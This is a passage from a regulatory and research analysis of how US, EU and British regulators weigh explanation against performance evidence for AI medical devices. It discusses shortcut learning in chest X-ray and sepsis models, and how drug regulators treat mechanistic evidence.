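Point 2(b) requires the design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". In machine learning, a model's parameters are usually its learned weights, and a large network has millions of them. If the phrase means those weights, a company would need mechanistic evidence to explain what they contribute.

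More likely, "parameters" has a narrower meaning here, covering things like the input variables and the main settings. The phrase appears in a list of design specifications, next to choices that engineers make before and during training, and nobody designs a neural network's weights one by one. But Annex VII, on assessment by notified bodies, refers to access to trained models "including its relevant parameters", where the word almost certainly means the weights. The text is loose enough for a company to file a mechanistic analysis under point 2(b), and researchers have experimented with filing circuits there. It probably doesn't allow a notified body to reject an application because the analysis is missing.

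Annex VII also entitles a notified body to examine the trained model, on a reasoned request, if this is necessary to assess conformity and every other reasonable means has proved insufficient. The European Union's amended Article 43(3) applies this power to products under the MDR. Access would not in itself explain how the model works, but an assessor who doubted the company's claim that the detector ignores drains could in principle use it to repeat the experiment.

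Two of the 2026 changes affect who can supply such evidence. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may now submit the Annex IV information in a simplified form. Notified bodies must accept this form, so they are less likely to demand deep analysis of these companies' networks. A change to Article 25 could help companies that build on someone else's model. The device maker and the supplier must specify in a written agreement the information and "technical access" that the device maker needs to comply. A supplier that ignores this duty risks a fine, whereas FDA's proposed master file for foundation models would depend on the developer's goodwill.

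### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right does not extend to most medical devices, because Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The invented detector would be high-risk because it falls under the MDR, which is listed in Annex I, so a patient whose collapsed lung it missed could not invoke Article 86. The patient might instead obtain the company's evidence in court under the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

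Systems for triaging patients in emergency care are a partial exception, because Annex III includes them and some are also medical devices. The European Union's amendments expressly provide for products that fall under both annexes, but only to settle which assessment procedure applies. Software that decides which patients in an emergency department see a doctor first could therefore come within Article 86. It is less clear whether the article covers a tool like CXRDetectAI, which moves suspicious X-rays up a radiologist's reading list, because it sorts images rather than patients.

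Even where Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation, the hospital, not the manufacturer, must provide it, and it need only cover how the hospital used the AI system in reaching its decision and what the decision mainly consisted of. A hospital could tell the patient that software ranked the case as non-urgent, that a nurse reviewed the ranking, and which symptoms the nurse considered. Hospitals rarely have access to a network's internals, and Article 86 doesn't require them to obtain it.

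### When the duties start, and whether they will last

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028. They were due to apply a year earlier, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III, the duties apply from December 2, 2027.

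Devices already on sale by then are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. If the invented detector reached the market in July 2028, for example, its makers could keep selling the same model without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. That deadline may apply to devices made for some public hospitals.

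Beyond a delay, manufacturers' associations wanted the high-risk requirements to reach medical devices through the MDR alone, and the European Parliament proposed moving the MDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a small part of the AI Act applies to products in Section B, and Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly. The compromise of May 7, 2026 did not include the move, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The position the European Parliament (2026) adopted on June 16 replaced its earlier amendments and matches the final law, which moved only machinery to Section B.

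It is still unclear whether Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act will apply directly to medical devices, for two reasons. First, the European Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 where the Act's requirements, including these two articles, may be limited because a product law such as the MDR already gives equivalent protection. Second, the EU is reforming the MDR itself. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal of December 2025. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. When the member states agreed their own position on December 8, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* again objected to weaker safety requirements for AI. The association's members earn money from testing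 products, so they have an interest in strict rules, but the risk they describe is real, because the reform could remove medical devices from the direct scope of Articles 13 and 14 before those articles take effect.

### Britain's regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices in Great Britain under regulations from 2002, which have no provisions specific to explaining a neural network. The agency set up a workstream on interpretability called Project Glass Box. According to Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, the project was to consider how human interpretability affects safety and effectiveness, and to produce guidance on making AI models transparent enough to be "reproducible and testable". That aim suits a reviewer's needs better than the transparency principles the MHRA later published with the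 FDA, which focus on users.

The MHRA returned to the subject in March 2025 with a workshop for regulators, clinicians, academics and companies. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, is explicitly not formal policy. It draws on BS/AAMI 34971, a standard for managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, which defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the manufacturer should justify this and reduce the risk in other ways. The makers of the invented detector might say they cannot fully explain their network and offer good results on patients without drains as the mitigation.

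The participants thought that regulators need "global" explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across all cases, while clinicians need "local" ones about a single patient. They were sceptical of current methods. Techniques such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, rely on models that themselves need explaining. Participants suggested comparing several methods to see whether they agree, and checking whether clinicians find the results plausible. Neither check shows that an explanation is faithful to the model, because several methods could agree on a plausible answer and all be wrong.

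The workshop's main example was OncoFlow, a tool that extracts facts from a cancer patient's records and matches them to possible treatments. Its developers provide a written statement of how it works and a flowchart of the steps behind each recommendation. A doctor could use the flowchart to notice that the software had overlooked a test result. The flowchart shows how information passes between the tool's components, but it doesn't explain the computation inside each language model.

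More recent British proposals put the emphasis on performance in use. An independent National Commission, which MHRA established in 2025, published its recommendations on September 10, 2026 after hearing from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones:

- staged authorisation, in which new models work under close supervision before getting fuller permission, like learner drivers
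- continuous monitoring throughout a device's life
- public information about the safety of particular devices
- stronger enforcement powers for MHRA

None of these recommendations calls for evidence about a model's internal computations. In related workshops, 78 members of the public gave accuracy top priority and saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. But according to Patient Safety Learning, the Commission's call for evidence found that transparency and explainability would be key to the continued use of AI. The government has yet to respond (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026), so the recommendations have not changed what a company must submit.

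### Where each system places explanation and performance

All three systems base the decision to allow a device mainly on performance, but they give explanation different roles. In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the reasons for a recommendation can exempt software from FDA oversight entirely. In the EU, devices will have to help users interpret their outputs, in addition to passing a full clinical evaluation. Britain treats explanation mostly as one way of managing risk.

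| System | Performance | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Valid scientific evidence, comparison with a predicate, and special controls for some devices | A condition of the exemption for decision support; otherwise mostly recommendations on labels and interfaces |
| European Union | Clinical evaluation under the MDR, plus the AI Act's accuracy requirements from August 2028 | Instructions, oversight tools and technical documentation under the AI Act from August 2028; Article 86 for few medical devices |
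| Great Britain | Assessment under the 2002 regulations; the National Commission would add staged authorisation and continuous monitoring | Standards and non-binding guidance, with justification and mitigation where a system is opaque |

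## What outcome testing shows and what it can miss

Regulators decide mainly on performance, so evidence about a network's internals is worth reviewing only if performance tests leave important questions unanswered. How much these tests leave unanswered depends on the kind of test and on whether the patients in it resemble those the device will be used on.

### What each kind of test establishes

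A test on stored cases is cheap, and testers can repeat it exactly when the software changes or split the results by hospital, age or scanner. But the result depends on how the cases were collected. A collection of already diagnosed patients would include few of the small collapsed lungs that doctors overlook. Testers can also learn little from stored cases about how often a hurried technician takes an image that the software can't read.

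A reader study includes clinicians and shows whether they benefit from the device's correct alerts and resist its false ones. But the cases are still usually archived, and the readers know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. If most of the patients with collapsed lungs in a reader study of the invented detector had chest drains, the study would mostly test detection of collapsed lungs that doctors had already found.

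A prospective study uses a clinic's own patients, staff and equipment, so the mix of cases is more realistic, and the researchers can count images that the software rejects. Most such studies still measure the software's accuracy rather than patients' health.

Only a randomised trial directly measures whether patients benefit. It can pick up effects that nobody planned for, such as radiologists taking less care over X-rays that the software didn't flag, and it requires no theory of how the device works. Its result is an average for the patients, hospitals and software version in the trial. If the hypothetical detector didn't help patients, the trial alone would not show whether the software had missed patients without drains or doctors had ignored its alerts.

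### IDx-DR and its trial

IDx-DR shows how convincing outcome evidence can be without a randomised trial. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It is autonomous, meaning that no clinician has to interpret the images as well. FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018, the first time the agency had authorised an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

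*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision, which the company, IDx, funded. The researchers enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care practices, all with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of each retina, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final.

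The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the 85% target. The trial's formal requirement was to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which it did comfortably. Even if the software had been wrong about all 40 participants without a usable expert grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

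An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected lower sensitivity in the prospective study because the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, the practice staff took poorer pictures than professionals would, and prospective recruitment made it harder to select patients who would favor the software. A reviewer with only the laboratory result would have expected the software to miss 3% of patients with the disease, rather than the 13% it missed in the study.

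IDx also had an argument for its software based on how it works. Its engineers built separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, including tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding, and fatty deposits called exudates. They trained the neural-network detectors on more than a million image patches, and another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a decision. Abràmoff and colleagues call this design "physiologically plausible". They argue that overlapping detectors are less affected by small changes in an image, and that the design lowers the risk of racial bias because the signs of the disease are the same in every ethnic group.

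The trial fits that argument but is a weak test of it. The researchers found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, too few to reveal any but a very large difference. The software raised fewer false alarms in people over 65. The researchers attribute this to the shiny inner membrane common in younger retinas, which the software can mistake for exudates. So a detector built for one lesion can still respond to something else, and in this case the researchers found the problem through outcome data.

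FDA noted in its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, that the software can analyse "the specific disease features that are important to a retina specialist". But FDA's special controls for this type of device require clinical performance data and do not mention a design based on lesions. A competitor could meet them with one large network and a good trial.

Makers of autonomous eye software have continued to run prospective studies. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival to IDx-DR, with more than 1,200 patients in total. The maker of IDx-DR ran a new study at eight practices when it paired its system with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*).

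### How companies test most cleared devices

Radiology software that assists a doctor is seldom tested in prospective studies. In 2025, Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston described the usual tests for each type of radiology device. They found that companies mostly validate assistive devices on stored images, as Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*. Prospective studies have become standard for autonomous image-reading software outside radiology.

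In *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, Diab and Lotter mainly argue that how rigorously a device is validated differs from how much of that validation outsiders can see. Both have worked on FDA-cleared devices, so they know the agency's unwritten expectations, though they also have some stake in the system's reputation. In their experience, FDA wants data from several clinical sites not used in training, and from patients who represent the intended population. A company may do all this and publish little of it, and Diab and Lotter warn that critics sometimes assume unreported tests were never done.

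Much of the information about how cleared devices were tested is missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that FDA had cleared by 2023 and found study details for only 368, of which 6 had a randomised trial. Where the method of data collection was known, 83% of the datasets were retrospective. Fewer than half the devices had a reported sample size, and the median reported size was 300. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the device applications in that field reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to a predicate device.

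Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, concludes that FDA is letting "under-validated" AI onto the market and should stop treating it as a device. Diab and Lotter's distinction weakens that argument where it relies on information missing from public summaries. But the distinction can't account for all the missing evidence, because prospective trials normally leave a public record, and Lunde could link only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to such a trial.

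An FDA reviewer sees the whole application, so secrecy is less of a problem than a lack of rigour. Diab and Lotter recommend prospective studies for software that interprets radiology images autonomously, but would allow retrospective ones for assistive devices. Under their proposals, the makers of the hypothetical detector could rely on stored X-rays from several hospitals. Those X-rays might not expose a shortcut that works at all of the hospitals.

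### Networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

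A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases.

To check that this was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When pneumonia was much more common at one hospital, the network did better on new images from the same two hospitals but no better in Indiana. The experiment strongly supports the explanation, although the size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

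Splitting their own results by hospital would also have revealed the problem, without any X-rays from Indiana. The joint network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined data but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, because recognising the hospital doesn't help when every patient comes from the same one.

The problem was more extreme in COVID-19 research. Researchers in a hurry often took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on such data and found that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Taking positive and negative cases from the same region of Spain did not eliminate the problem.

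The researchers then tested the small markers that technicians place on each X-ray to show left or right, because the marker style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the networks' outputs more than swapping random patches of the same size did. This test requires no access to the model's internals, but the researchers first had to suspect the markers, which heatmaps had brought to their attention.

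Testing at a new hospital is the usual remedy for such faults, but DeGrave and colleagues explain that it can fail because some shortcuts also work there and may partly explain good results. Their networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative cases in both collections. A network could also recognise a patient's sex at almost any hospital and use a difference in infection rates between the sexes.

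DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they also recommend better data collection, and the marker swap was an ordinary controlled test. Careful curation seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that one popular COVID-19 collection had differences in sharpness and contrast that a network could exploit, but found none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Its detectors could find only the kinds of shortcut they were built to find.

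### Chest drains in numbers

In *Hidden Stratification*, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that others had trained on the NIH chest X-rays. Its AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87, in line with published results. When they reviewed the network's mistakes by eye, they noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without chest drains. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every collapsed-lung image in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the positive cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

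The effect on a device's headline accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose the hypothetical detector catches 95% of collapsed lungs when there is a drain and 60% when there isn't. Its overall sensitivity is an average of the two, weighted by how many patients are in each group:

- Company's test, where 80% of positive cases have drains: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%
- Emergency department, where 10% have drains: 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 60% = 63.5%

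Among 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, the same software would miss 120 cases with the test's mix of patients and 365 with the emergency department's mix. Of those 365 patients, 360 would have no chest drain.

The test's margin of error does not cover this gap. If the test included 300 collapsed lungs, the 95% confidence interval around 88% would run from about 84% to 92%, well above 63.5%. The interval accounts for chance variation in drawing patients from the same mix, but not for a change in the mix. Testing 3,000 cases from the same source would give a narrower interval, still around 88%.

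The company could detect the lower sensitivity in patients without drains from the 300 cases it already has, once someone labels which X-rays show a drain. About 60 of the cases have no drain. If sensitivity in that group were 60%, the confidence interval would be roughly 48% to 72%, far below the 95% sensitivity for patients with drains.

### What 300 cases can rule out

Testing can miss rare failures even in a perfectly representative sample. If the true rate of some failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 cases, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

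The rule gives much weaker assurance for small groups. Suppose 1% of patients have an unusual implant that can make the invented detector fail. A test on 300 patients would include three of them on average, and there is about a 5% chance that it would include none. If it included three and the detector got all three right, the failure rate for patients with the implant could still be as high as 63%.

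### Failures since the early shortcut studies

Even in newer and larger models, average accuracy can hide failures on specific diagnoses. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five publicly available models that answer questions about medical images. The test used 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each of seven findings. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs and instead wrote fluent denials describing well-expanded lungs. Two others, MedGemma and Lingshu, detected 38% and 67% of the same cases.

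On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, the same two models again missed all 432, including the 144 largest. The failure was therefore not due to poor images or doubtful labels. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size caught only 4% of the cases in the original set. Yet a probe could detect signs of collapsed lung in the smaller models' internal activations.

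The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the two failing models scored only 53% and 52% overall, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and no reviewer would have passed them. MedGemma better shows how an average can mislead. It had the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but missed most of the collapsed lungs and wrongly reported a different lung problem in 68% of the patients without it. Kale and Bajwa tested research models rather than cleared devices, but their remedy of reporting results separately for each finding would suit both.

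Software that doesn't use images can also fail at new sites. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Lunde recounts a 2021 evaluation by Wong and others, which found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

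That model was a form of logistic regression, not a neural network. It added up weighted facts from a patient's record, including whether antibiotics had been ordered. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that this input may have contributed to the model's poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order, like a chest drain, reflects a judgment that a clinician has already made. Anyone with access to the formula could have seen antibiotics listed as an input.

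Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it prospectively on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It beat the first version at all four, but its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, even though each system had tuned it on its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

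Wong and colleagues also checked whether the second version shared the first version's fault of repeating doctors' suspicions. They recalculated accuracy using only predictions from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the second version is doing more than repeating those suspicions. The researchers could settle this with outcome data because they knew from the first version what to check.

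### Which gaps more data would close

More outcome data would resolve much of this uncertainty. Larger tests narrow the margin of error and include more people from small groups. Tests at new hospitals expose shortcuts that work only at the old ones, prospective studies correct an unrealistic mix of patients, and randomised trials measure benefit. A prospective study of the invented detector in emergency departments would find a sensitivity near 63.5% even if nobody running it had considered drains. The reviewer could refuse the application on that figure alone, but the company would still have to work out what was wrong.

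Once someone has identified a shortcut, ordinary tests are usually enough to measure it and check a repair. Graf, Sitek and colleagues knew about the drain problem when they built the detector described in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020). They reported similar performance with and without drains, and used the detector to find real cases that doctors had missed.

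*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that, for shortcut learning in general, more data of the same kind does little about a shortcut that nobody has identified. Testers can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to them, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that hospital records omit many properties of the image signal that affect performance. A shortcut that holds at every test site is even harder to detect. If hospitals everywhere used portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, the invented detector could learn to recognise the machine and pass every test, then fail when a hospital began using portable machines for everyone.

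Looking inside the network is one way to find out where to check for failures, but there are easier ways. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the drain problem by having a radiologist review the mistakes. They also tried automatically sorting the test images into groups with similar internal activations. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84% of the images in the group with few errors and 17% in the group with many, which would have been a strong hint. The same method failed to separate the important groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

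Reviewing a detector's mistakes can expose a flaw only if the flaw causes mistakes in the test. If every collapsed lung in the company's test set had a chest drain, the detector might miss almost none of them, and a radiologist would have no errors to examine that showed its reliance on drains. An experiment that switched off the network's response to drains could still show that it depended on them.

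## How drug regulation weighs evidence of mechanism

Drug regulators have long dealt with treatments that work for unknown reasons and treatments that ought to work but have little trial evidence. People on both sides of the argument about medical AI cite this experience.

### The case for judging AI by its results

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine doesn't need to know how an algorithm reaches its answers. Critics had objected that machine learning uses no medical theory, finds correlations rather than causes, and is opaque, but London replied that much of medicine shares these features. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on theories about the body that they were confident in. London concluded that regulators should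 rely on rigorous tests of an algorithm's accuracy for a precisely stated use.

London gives the example of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It ranked people with asthma as low risk because hospitals treated them so intensively that few of them died. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home could have endangered those patients. London's remedy is to specify what the model is for and validate it for that purpose, while many people take the case as a reason to prefer simpler models that a person can inspect.

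The argument depends on the quality of the tests. Aspirin and lithium were tested in randomised trials, while most cleared AI devices have been tested only for accuracy on stored cases. The pneumonia model would probably have scored well on stored cases, since the patients with asthma did survive.

Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves accept much of London's position but object to comparing AI tools with drugs. A drug treats the patient directly, whereas an AI tool is an instrument designed for a purpose, like a stethoscope. They argue that regulators should therefore look at how developers built the tool as well as how accurate it is. Developers would document and justify their technical choices, from selecting the problem to deploying the model, including the value judgements behind those choices. Ratti and Graves base this partly on a 2019 FDA discussion paper, which combined performance requirements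 with good practice in managing data, training and evaluation.

Under this proposal, the makers of the hypothetical collapsed-lung detector would have to explain why they trained it on X-rays of patients who already had chest drains. Having to explain this might expose the shortcut without anyone examining the network's internals. But Ratti and Graves want an explanation of the engineers' decisions, not of the network's computations. A company could justify every decision and still not know whether its network had learned to find the lung edge or the drain.

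### Whether a cause needs a mechanism

Philosophers of medicine have had a related argument about causes in general. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis. According to the version in Williamson (2019), *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, establishing a cause in medicine normally requires showing both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for possible confounders, and that some mechanism can account for the correlation.

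The second requirement is needed because correlations have many other possible explanations, including chance, biased measurement and confounders that nobody thought of. Williamson's example is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) assessment of whether mobile phones cause cancer. The largest study found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study agreed. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so IARC considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out a causal link.

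The thesis requires researchers to establish that a mechanism exists, but not how it works in detail. Williamson counts clinical studies among the possible sources of evidence for a mechanism, so a good randomised trial of the hypothetical detector could do much to meet both requirements, even if nobody had traced any of its circuits.

Critics say that medicine has established some causes without knowing the mechanism. The best-known case is smoking. In 1962, before researchers had established how smoke causes tumours, Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded from population studies that smoking causes lung cancer. It proposed education campaigns and restrictions on smoking in public. The philosopher Jeremy Howick adds that doctors accepted deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and identified soot as a cause of scrotal cancer, before anyone had established the mechanisms.

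Defenders can reply that the population studies were themselves evidence that some mechanism existed. That saves the thesis, but it also means a mechanism adds little to a sufficiently strong correlation. Donald Gillies, another philosopher, prefers a weaker version in which the mechanism only has to be plausible given background knowledge. This version fits the smoking case better, and it suggests that regulators should treat evidence of mechanism as useful support rather than a requirement.

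### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning against trusting a mechanism too much. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives.

The researchers first gave the drugs to potential participants and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo. By the time the comparison began, they had confirmed the intended effect on the heart in every participant. Echt and colleagues published the results for the two drugs in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

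| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Doctors had correctly believed that extra beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed these beats, but they wrongly assumed that suppressing them would prevent deaths. They also underestimated the drugs' ability to trigger fatal rhythms.

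Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning on two conditions. There must be no gaps in what is known about the mechanisms linking the treatment to an outcome that matters to patients. The reasoning must also account for mechanisms being complex and probabilistic. The case for the heart-rhythm drugs met neither condition, because nobody had established that reducing extra beats would reduce deaths, and few people had allowed for the drugs' other effects on the heart.

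### The charge of bias

Howick also argued in 2019 that giving mechanisms more weight as evidence "plays into the hands of industry", because companies would have more ways to make a weak drug look good. Other critics point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval from the FDA largely on mechanistic evidence. That evidence seems to have been weak, and the company later abandoned the drug.

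*Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which Williamson co-wrote, responds to these criticisms. Evidential Pluralism, which grew out of his thesis with Russo, is the theory that evaluators should examine studies of mechanisms alongside studies of correlation.

Jones and colleagues argue against calling mechanistic studies low-quality as a group, since they range from simulations to randomised trials. Evaluators can check each study for bias with a tool suited to its design. Because different designs have different biases, agreement between studies of different designs is more convincing than agreement between several studies of one kind. Evaluators must also consider all the relevant studies, which makes it harder to pick only the favourable ones. They should call a treatment effective only if they are confident that further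 research won't overturn that judgement.

This is a good defence of panels like IARC's, which search widely for evidence and have strict rules on conflicts of interest. It is a weaker defence of a company's application, because the company decides what experiments to run on its own network. Jones and colleagues note that mechanistic studies of drugs are often free of industry funding, but industry would usually fund such studies of a secret commercial algorithm. The biases might not be independent either. If the makers of the invented detector used the same X-rays for their accuracy tests and their experiments on the network, an unrepresentative collection could distort both.

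### Confirmatory evidence beside a single trial

US drug law gives mechanism a formal but secondary role. A company must show that its drug is effective with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations. FDA generally took this to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, meaning supporting evidence from other sources. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), about half of the drugs FDA approved in 2025 relied on a single late-stage trial.

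On February 18, 2026, FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief medical and scientific officer, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that this exception would become the default. Their examples of confirmatory evidence included "mechanistic science", animal models and data on related diseases. They wrote that FDA might still require two trials if a drug's mechanism was "nebulous" or nonspecific.

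FDA's June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), offers two ways to rely on one trial: combine it with a source of strong confirmatory evidence, or combine a "highly persuasive" trial with evidence from early-phase studies. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Early studies of a drug's mechanism and dose can also help. But the more limited or indirect the supporting evidence is, the more persuasive the trial has to be, so a good account of the mechanism is unlikely to make up for a weak trial.

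Mechanism can also affect the statistics. FDA proposes that the threshold for a statistically significant result should depend on how likely the drug was to work before the trial began. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, each in one trial, and the trials pass 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't:

- If 500 of the drugs work, 450 effective drugs and about 12 ineffective ones pass, so about 97% of the successes are real.
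- If only 50 work, 45 effective drugs and about 24 ineffective ones pass, so only about 65% of the successes are real.

A well-understood mechanism is one reason to think a drug resembles those in the more promising group, but CAST showed that experts can badly misjudge that resemblance. In the draft, FDA also prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive. It treats surrogate endpoints, which are indirect measures like the extra heartbeats in CAST, as an alternative that needs scientific justification.

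### The plausible mechanism framework

FDA has proposed a larger role for mechanism when a disease is too rare for ordinary trials. On February 23, 2026, it released FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft that mainly covers gene editing and RNA-based therapies for severe genetic diseases. Arnold & Porter lists five elements:

1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality has a clear connection to the disease.
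2. The therapy targets that abnormality or a biological change close to it.
3. Researchers know well how the disease progresses without treatment.
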